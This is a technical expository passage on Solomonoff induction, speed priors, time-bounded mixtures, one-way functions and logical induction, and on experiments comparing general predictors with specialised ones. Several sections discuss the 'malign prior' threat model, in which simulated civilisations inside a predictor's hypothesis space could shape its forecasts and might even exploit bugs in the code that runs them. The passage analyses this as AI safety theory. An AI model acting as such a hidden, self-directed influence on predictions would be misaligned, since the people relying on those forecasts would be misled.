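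Filan, Hutter and Leike calculate in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that the first k phases of the search take 2^(k+1)(k − 1) + 2 steps. For 30 phases, that is about 62 billion steps, which would take about a minute at a billion steps per second. A 100-bit program that runs for a thousand steps finishes in phase 110. Reaching the end of that phase would take about nine trillion years, even at 10^15 steps per second. In practice, the search would never reach a 4,000-bit program, however fast the program was.

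A cleverer search might do better. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) studies searches that use only a candidate program's score, which is how much of the data it reproduces. Levin's search and simulated evolution are examples. In one case, a program contains a hidden binary number of k digits, and every wrong number scores zero. Searching by score takes (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about 550 billion for 40 digits. A method that reads the data can calculate the number from the first output term with a few arithmetic operations per digit.

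Silva also proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into a search by score at best roughly halves the number of candidates to test. If the shortest program has 100 bits and the search starts with 60 bits of relevant knowledge, the worst case still means testing roughly 2^40 candidates (about a trillion). Methods that read the data can avoid this much searching, but they miss some programs. Silva's own system combines both approaches. It found programs that compressed the data and predicted unseen terms for 606 of 2,095 distinct sequences. One of these programs is 74.5 bits long and generates 500 bits of the chaotic pattern of Rule 30.

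### Speed priors

A speed prior turns Levin's search into a mixture that gives slow programs less weight. Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2000. In his version, the total prior probability of everything the search cannot compute within t steps is inversely proportional to t. He applied this to the universe and concluded that the probability of its lasting 2^n times longer than it already has is at most 2^(−n), which is about one in a thousand for n = 10.

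In Schmidhuber's mixture, a k-bit program that takes t steps has a weight of about 2^(−2k)/t. Filan and colleagues introduced a variant with weight 2^(−k)/t. If a k-bit program generates n bits of data in n² steps, the variant's total log loss on those bits is at most k + 2 log₂ n, or k + 40 after a million bits. This bound grows very slowly with n, whereas the universal mixture's bound is constant.

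If the generator instead takes 2^n steps to produce n bits, the bound becomes k + n. This is no better than what the coin-flip predictor achieves, so the bound does not guarantee that the variant learns anything.

Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. If someone who knows the source has an expected total loss of L, the variant's expected loss is at most 2D + 2√(LD) higher, where D grows in proportion to log n. The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1 per forecast, such as a loss of 1 for each wrong guess. With that loss, L is 0 for sources without randomness, so the number of wrong guesses is at most proportional to log n.

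The proof of the logarithmic limit covers Schmidhuber's original version only when the source has no randomness. A program that generates coin tosses needs one bit of input per toss, and counting each of those bits twice adds a penalty that grows with the data.

Both mixtures are computable, but the known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant. For Schmidhuber's version, 20 phases of Levin's search, or about 40 million steps, are enough to guarantee missing less than a millionth of the total probability. The proof for the variant guarantees the same accuracy only after about two million phases, and the number of steps has about 600,000 digits.

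No polynomial-time method can closely approximate either mixture on all data. If one existed, Putnam's construction would give a fast program whose sequence the method predicts badly, but the loss bounds show that the mixtures learn every such sequence. Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time on data that a fast program generates, but the proven limit on its number of steps is proportional to 2^(2k), where k is the generating program's length in bits. A 1,000-bit program could therefore multiply the work by 2^2,000.

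Speed priors are also a weak defence against simulated worlds. The civilisation program's 10^100 steps reduce its weight by a factor of 10^100, which is equivalent to adding 332 bits to its length. This penalty is large enough to settle disputes over tens of bits, like the one between Christiano and Cohen, if the competing program is fast, but it barely reduces the advantage of a program that is 996,000 bits shorter than its rival.

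### A mixture with fixed limits

A simpler time-bounded mixture gives equal weight to every string of N bits and runs each as a program for at most T steps per forecast. If the expert's program is k bits long, with k ≤ N, and needs at most T steps per forecast, then 2^(N−k) of the 2^N strings begin with her program and make the same forecasts she does. Her forecasts therefore carry 2^(−k) of the weight, and by the usual dominance argument the mixture's regret against her is at most k bits.

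The difficulty is that each forecast takes about 2^N × T steps. With N = 40 and T = one million, a computer that performs 10^15 steps per second needs about 18 minutes. With N = 60, it needs about 36 years. To include the million-bit expert, N would have to be at least a million, although running her program alone takes one second. Anyone who already has her program can mix it with any 999 others at equal weights and fall at most about 10 bits behind her.

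A predictor can keep its total running time polynomial by admitting longer programs very slowly. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk in which the permitted length grows only as the logarithm of the amount of data. If the limit after n observations is log₂ n bits, there are only about n programs to run. But after a million observations the limit is still only about 20 bits, and the method would not run a 4,000-bit program until it had 2^4,000 observations.

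A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* favoured a mixture with fixed limits because it is computable and keeps the regret bound. A second commenter pointed out that a time limit usually excludes our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes too much computation. The remaining programs would be approximations found by brute force, which need not describe how the world works. The first commenter, who only wanted good predictions, replied that most science outside particle physics is also a search for useful approximations. The second answered that when scientists compare theories, they count the complexity of the theory but not that of the approximations they derive from it.

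### Long heuristics with short origins

Christiano made a similar point in the discussion of Cohen's proposal for a safe AI system, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (first called "Asymptotically Benign AGI"). Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to state, and a fast approximation good enough for forecasting takes N bits, where N is much larger. A program can contain the n bits of physics and something that does science, then derive the approximation, even though a speed prior seems to require a program with all N bits. Long heuristics may therefore come from short programs.

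Cohen replied that a short program could search for the approximation without simulating any scientists. Christiano objected that a brute-force search would take so long that a speed prior would give it almost no weight. If the approximation is 100,000 bits long, trying every candidate takes about 2^100,000 attempts. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 100,000, so the penalty for time cancels the bits saved by using a shorter program.

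Reasoning could be much quicker. If a civilisation can evolve and derive the approximation in 10^100 steps, the time penalty is 332 bits, which brings the total for the 4,000-bit program to only about 4,332 bits. Cohen suspected that some powerful search method also has a short description, as many useful algorithms do. Christiano asked for a search method that no simulated reasoner would beat on both length and speed, and Cohen did not have a complete example.

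The derivation takes too many steps to finish within a fixed time limit. Doing it once and reusing the result would not help much, because even if the civilisation's work served a trillion forecasts, the derivation would still average 10^88 steps per forecast.

Using the finished heuristics could also be slow. If the civilisation runs them on a computer inside its own world, the program has to simulate that computer's physics. If each step of the simulated computer takes 10^40 steps of the real one, a heuristic of 10^15 steps would take 10^55. The program can avoid this by copying the heuristics out and running them directly on the reference machine, but not every machine allows that at full speed. A commenter gave the example of the programming language C, which has no command for running a string of text as a C program at full speed. Another suggested that the inhabitants could exploit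 a bug in the code that implements their physics.

Christiano thought that a steep enough penalty for running time might exclude simulated reasoners, but that how steep it had to be would depend on how much computation the physics requires. If speed were all that mattered, a table of stored answers could beat any program that had to compute them, but the table gives no predictions for cases it leaves out. Cohen later replaced the prior in his proposal. According to his notes on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the published argument depends on an assumption about memory, the "Space Requirements Assumption".

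Even if a short program can generate long heuristics, it has to derive them before it can use them. Evolution and earlier scientists have already done most of that work for the meteorologist. Her program can start from the results, while the civilisation program has to repeat a comparable history before its first forecast.

### One-way functions and extrapolation

An efficient predictor may be unable to find the program that generates the data, even if that program is short and fast. The obstacle is one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of cryptography relies on them.

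Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudo-random generator whose output no polynomial-time method can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 1,000 bits and the generator's code has 500. The universal mixture loses at most about 1,500 bits on the sequence, however long it is. An efficient predictor without the seed can barely exceed 50% accuracy on each bit, so it loses about a million bits on the first million. An expert who knows the seed loses nothing and needs very little time. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can give the weak claim's guarantee, even against experts whose programs are short and fast.

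Russell Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that this obstacle is the only one, in the sense that every polynomial-time program that turns random bits into data can be extrapolated efficiently if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Extrapolating a program means seeing the start of its output and sampling a continuation with the right probabilities. Liu and Pass describe the result in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020).

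Take a supposed one-way function f and a program that picks a random input r, then outputs f(r) followed by r. Anyone who can extrapolate this program's output from f(r) can find an input that produces f(r), and so can invert f. Conversely, the map from a program's random bits to the start of its output is easy to compute, and if it is also easy to invert, a predictor can sample random bits that would have produced the data so far, then run the program further to predict what comes next.

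Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, rank five kinds of efficient learning, with universal extrapolation as the most demanding. The least demanding requires only performing slightly better than chance on average over efficiently generated tasks, but even this is impossible if one-way functions exist. The learning tasks in the theorems include every function that a circuit of a given size can compute, so the result is consistent with the success of trained neural networks.

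The survey also describes when Solomonoff induction has an efficient version. It is enough that an efficient randomised algorithm can distinguish strings that have a short, fast program from strings that have no short program at all. The method for using such an algorithm has three main steps:

1. Give more probability to data that short programs can produce within a time limit, as in Solomonoff's method.
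2. Split the past data into large blocks. Programs can read the earlier blocks freely, and the predictor has to match only the part of the current block seen so far.
3. Sample a continuation of the current block.

Splitting the past into blocks is necessary because matching all of it at once can take time exponential in its "computational depth". This is roughly how many bits longer its shortest fast description is than its shortest description with no time limit. Depth accumulates slowly and spreads over the blocks, so most blocks have little of it, and sampling takes only polynomial time.

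Efficiency also seems to require more data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary Solomonoff induction needs about s/(ε²δ) observations to come within ε of the true probabilities on all but a fraction δ of occasions, where s is the length of the source's program. The proven requirement for the efficient version, when predicting one bit at a time, is s/(ε⁶δ⁵). For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both at 0.1, the efficient version's requirement is 100 trillion observations instead of a million. Goldberg and colleagues ask whether an efficient method could match the smaller number.

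A learner can avoid the obstacle by predicting less. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) consider inputs from any unknown process that a program can simulate in polynomial time. The learner predicts only a label for each input, and a fixed rule from a known class determines the labels. For example, the rule might be that it rains whenever the barometer is below some unknown level.

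The learner uses a single simulator that gives every such process at least a certain share of its probability. It draws complete sample histories from the simulator, uses them to make a list of candidate rules, and weights the rules by their record on the real data. It never has to sample a continuation of the real past, which would be infeasible if one-way functions exist. Its average number of errors per forecast tends to zero at a rate that depends on the time-bounded complexity of the process.

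The running time of this method grows exponentially with the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For the barometer rule, the dimension is 1. The method also requires the true rule to belong to the class. Voitovych and colleagues prove that if it does not, a learner with only complete sample histories can make errors at a constant rate, even when the class is as simple as the barometer rule. A meteorologist whose skill does not fit a simple class could keep her advantage over such a learner.

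### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard a logic problem called 3-SAT is. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. The refutation shows that the exponent can grow more slowly than n.

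This does not make universal prediction efficient. One-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time methods, and the new running time can still be far longer than polynomial. If the exponent were n/log₂ n, a problem with a million variables would still take about 2^50,000 steps. The result does rule out especially strong one-way functions, those that a circuit with a number of gates proportional to n can compute but that take 2^(cn) steps to invert. It does not affect the equivalence between the existence of one-way functions and the infeasibility of extrapolation.

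The refutation also leaves the search for long-running programs about as hard as before. The question "does any N-bit program produce these data within T steps?" can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but the usual translation needs at least about T variables. If N is 1,000 and T is a billion, the exponent in the solving time could be much larger than 1,000 even if it grows more slowly than T, so trying all 2^1,000 programs might be quicker. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would rule out one-way functions and make efficient extrapolation possible, but whether such an algorithm exists is the open P versus NP problem.

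### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Each probability is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The method competes with every efficient betting strategy.

In this method, imaginary traders buy and sell these shares. A trader is efficient if it can compute its trades for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in statements that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly selling such shares. A logical inductor's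 prices for these statements must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better.

The algorithm works from a list of all efficient traders. On day n, it combines the first n of them into one trader, with a limit on how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit, whatever the truth is. Such prices exist because each trader's purchases must change gradually as prices change. A correct forecast for Anna existed for the same reason when her choice of door responded gradually to the number on the screen.

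In the limit, the prices become consistent with one another, and the price of every provable statement approaches one dollar. The limiting prices also dominate the universal mixture, meaning they give every finite sequence of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the mixture gives it. But no program can compute the limiting prices, and there is no general way to tell how close the prices on a given day are to them.

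Suppose daily rainfall reports settle some of the statements. If the meteorologist's probabilities stayed noticeably better than the market's, a trader could use her program to profit without limit, so her advantage cannot last forever. However, the k-th trader on the list does not enter until day k, so if the list is ordered by length, a trader that uses her million-bit program might not enter until about day 2^1,000,000.

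The civilisation program also counts as efficient, because 10^100 steps per day is constant and therefore polynomial in n, so a logical inductor must eventually compete with it. A 4,000-bit trader using that program might enter after about 2^4,000 days, and from then on the algorithm would have to calculate its trades along with the other traders'.

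## General predictors measured against specialised ones

Nobody can run a program for 10^100 steps, so no experiment can test the strong claim directly. But researchers have compared general predictors with ones built for a single subject. They have also trained neural networks on the output of random programs to find out how much a network can learn about prediction before it receives any real data.

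### Compression as a test of prediction

Arithmetic coding can use any predictor to compress a file, and the compressed size is almost exactly the predictor's log loss on that file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their forecast probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, then repeats this within that part for the next symbol, and so on to the end of the file. If the actual symbols had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval has a width of 1/64. The total log loss is then 6 bits, and a binary number that identifies the interval needs at most two more. Anyone with the same predictor can retrace the steps and recover the file.

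*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare standard compressors with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on text. The test files were a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. Among the standard compressors, PNG is designed for images, FLAC is designed for sound, and LZMA2 is general-purpose. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

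| | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, leaving out its own size | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla, including its own size | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, not counting the model's own size. It processed only 2,048 bytes at a time, so it had to pick up the patterns of each image or recording from a very short stretch of data. A model that predicts text well can't necessarily do this. The small network, with 3.2 million parameters, did well on Wikipedia but more than doubled the size of the image and speech files. Chinchilla's result on text is less informative because its training data included Wikipedia.

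Counting the model's size reverses the result. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the code for a standard compressor takes a few kilobytes at most. Chinchilla saves about 105 megabytes more than PNG on each gigabyte of images, so it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of images before the savings made up for its size. The general predictor was more accurate than the specialised ones but millions of times longer, and the strong claim requires it to be much shorter.

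Delétang and colleagues mention another way to count, called prequential coding, which replaces the size of the trained network with the size of the script that trains it, plus the log loss the network incurs while it learns. This treats a language model as a fairly short program that derives its own long heuristics. If both sides already had Chinchilla's training text, only the script's length would count. Even then, the script is unlikely to be much shorter than FLAC, which takes up a few kilobytes.

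LZMA2 comes closer to a short general program that beats specialists, since it narrowly beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. Its advantage came from looking far back in the file. When Delétang and colleagues split the data into separate 2,048-byte pieces for every compressor, LZMA2 fell behind both specialists. It compressed images to 62.4% of their original size, against 61.7% for PNG, and speech to 38.2%, against 30.3% for FLAC.

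Language models did less well in later tests on sound. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to a wider range of recordings, and FLAC compressed better than the language model in nearly all cases. On one set of 8-bit recordings, FLAC made the files about six times smaller and the language model about four times. The language model did better on two other 8-bit sets. Increasing its size from 7 to 13 billion parameters hardly helped and often made compression worse.

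Neural networks now hold the records for compressing text. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry for the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, is a version of CMIX. CMIX combines many networks to predict each bit. Versions of CMIX and NNCP hold the top two places on another text benchmark. NNCP starts with an untrained network that learns from the file while compressing it, so there are no trained parameters to store. These programs specialise in text, so their success doesn't show that a more general program would do better.

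### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train neural networks to imitate the universal mixture. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained the networks to predict the programs' outputs of up to 256 symbols. In theory, a large enough network trained on enough of this data would learn a time-bounded mixture, since short programs turn up more often than long ones.

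The exact mixture is incomputable, so nobody can measure how close the networks came to it. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead removed redundant instructions from the program behind each sequence and used the shortened program's probability to calculate a ceiling on the mixture's log loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this ceiling, even without access to the programs. But the ceiling is loose, because many other programs can print the same output and add to the mixture's probability for it. A network's loss could therefore fall below the ceiling and still be much higher than the mixture's.

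A separate experiment used sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits before it. A method called Context Tree Weighting computes the optimal forecasts for these sequences. After training on about 64 million of them, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, matched this method almost exactly. Smaller networks did worse. When the sequences were four times as long as those used in training, the LSTMs performed best and the transformers failed.

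That match shows that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses, as Solomonoff induction requires. It doesn't show that a general predictor can equal a specialist, because these networks had trained on the specialist's own kind of data. Networks trained only on random programs are a better test. On 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers among them became slightly more accurate. The LSTMs benefited most on the sequences with a known optimum.

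### From random computation to real data

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tested whether such training helps with real text. He passed random characters through a neural network with random parameters, which turned them into partly predictable strings, and then passed some of these through further random networks. He trained a transformer on about 20 million of the strings and tested it on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, none of which it had seen.

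Bloem compared the transformer with a Markov model, which predicts each character by counting what followed the last few characters earlier in the same passage. The transformer did substantially better on the real data, and larger transformers did better still, but the Markov model won on most of the artificial tests. In one of these, every six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse. A perfect predictor would lose only half a bit per character, but the transformer did not learn the pattern. Bloem says the word "universal" is a slight overstatement for his method.

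He also trained the transformer further on Wikipedia or on the code of the Linux operating system. It reached about the same final accuracy as a network trained from scratch, but needed about a million fewer real examples. That reduction is small compared with the 20 million artificial strings used in the earlier training, so the earlier training is worthwhile only if many tasks reuse it.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train a learner to predict the output of programs written by a second network, the generator. They reward the generator when a program's output would push the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. Output that the learner already predicts well, or cannot learn to predict, receives little reward. Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would fail, because it could write programs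 that print random bytes.

The learner's predictions of text, images, music and speech improved steadily as training continued, though it never trained on real data. The researchers used some real text and DNA only to choose settings such as the learning rate. Learners that trained on programs drawn from a fixed distribution favouring short ones, as in Solomonoff induction, improved much more slowly. None of 164 million programs from that distribution printed the Fibonacci numbers or powers of a fixed number, whereas the generator had found programs for both by round 512.

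The experiment also included specialist networks trained on artificial grammars, whose nested structure resembles that of language. They beat the self-play learner on text and code but lost to it on images, music and speech. So a predictor with built-in assumptions about a subject still beat the general one on that subject, even though neither had been trained on real examples.

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing the structure that many kinds of data share, such as copying and nesting, from "contingent information", the facts of a particular world. Self-play can supply the shared structure but not the facts, such as the hill heights that the meteorologist knows. The results suggest that a program could acquire some of her general skill from computation alone, but they don't show that it could acquire enough to beat her.

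### Puzzles without training data

In each puzzle of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, such as "move every object one square to the right", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, treat this as a compression problem. They look for a short program that prints the whole puzzle and may fill in any answer, assuming that the shortest such program will usually fill in the right one.

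Searching through all programs would take too long, so the CompressARC system considers only programs built around a particular kind of neural network. For each puzzle, it starts with an untrained network and adjusts it for about 20 minutes to reduce the estimated number of bits needed to specify the network's input and correct its output. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while an ordinary network trained under the same restrictions solved 0.75%. OpenAI's o3, which was trained on internet-scale data, had already scored 87.5% on a different set of the puzzles in 2024.

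This is good evidence that looking for short descriptions helps when data are scarce. But Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to suit these puzzles. For example, rotating the grids or swapping the colours doesn't change how it treats a puzzle. The network is also small only by the standards of modern AI. Its 76,000 parameters would take about 1.2 million bits at two bytes each, and CompressARC treats their length as fixed in the quantity it minimises.

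### Whether the results support Solomonoff induction

Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that this could be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. If so, training on large amounts of varied text would serve the same purpose as training on random programs, with the advantage that text written by people suits the tasks people care about. Solomonoff's theory has also led to methods that work. Because of it, researchers tried training networks on the output of random computations, and found that this can, surprisingly, make them better at predicting English.

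Sterkenburg doubts that such results say much about Solomonoff induction, since any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it on some reference machine. He discusses a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues gave neural networks random parameters and recorded which logical functions the networks computed. Simple functions, as measured by a common compression algorithm, came up exponentially more often than complex ones. Mingard and colleagues noted a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but points out that every predictor favours whatever some compression method makes short. He thinks the useful question is which kinds of data suit this particular preference.

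*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that a low log loss does not show that a model weights programs by length. A compressor can do well by exploiting statistical patterns, such as common words, without finding any program that generates the data. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but the digits contain almost no statistical patterns for an ordinary compressor to exploit.

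The self-play experiment somewhat supports Sterkenburg's argument. The fixed distribution and the generator drew on the same space of programs, so the large difference between them came from which programs they favoured. Since many distributions over programs lead to a universal mixture, universality alone cannot explain why one works better than another. But the generator found its useful programs by searching the space that Solomonoff's theory describes, without any human knowledge of text or images. The experiments are better evidence that the theory is a useful source of training methods than that it explains why neural networks predict well.

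### A thousand steps and 10^100 steps

The networks in these experiments have many parameters and produce each forecast quickly, unlike a short program that simulates a world. The random programs are short, but those of Grau-Moya and colleagues stop after 1,000 steps and have only 200 memory cells. Even at one byte per cell, that memory could hold only three of the 64-byte strings in the artificial-life system BFF.

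Counting the training as part of the run makes little difference. The learners in the self-play experiment had fewer than 25 million parameters and trained on at most about 34 billion bytes. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per byte, their training took about 5 × 10^18 operations, while the imagined civilisation program takes 10^100 steps to make a single forecast.

More computation helped at the scales researchers could test. Bloem's transformer predicted better when he passed the training strings through several random networks instead of one, and later versions of the self-play generator produced more useful programs than earlier ones. But these gains came from finding patterns such as repetition and nesting, and nothing in the experiments resembled an inhabitant who could reason about the weather.
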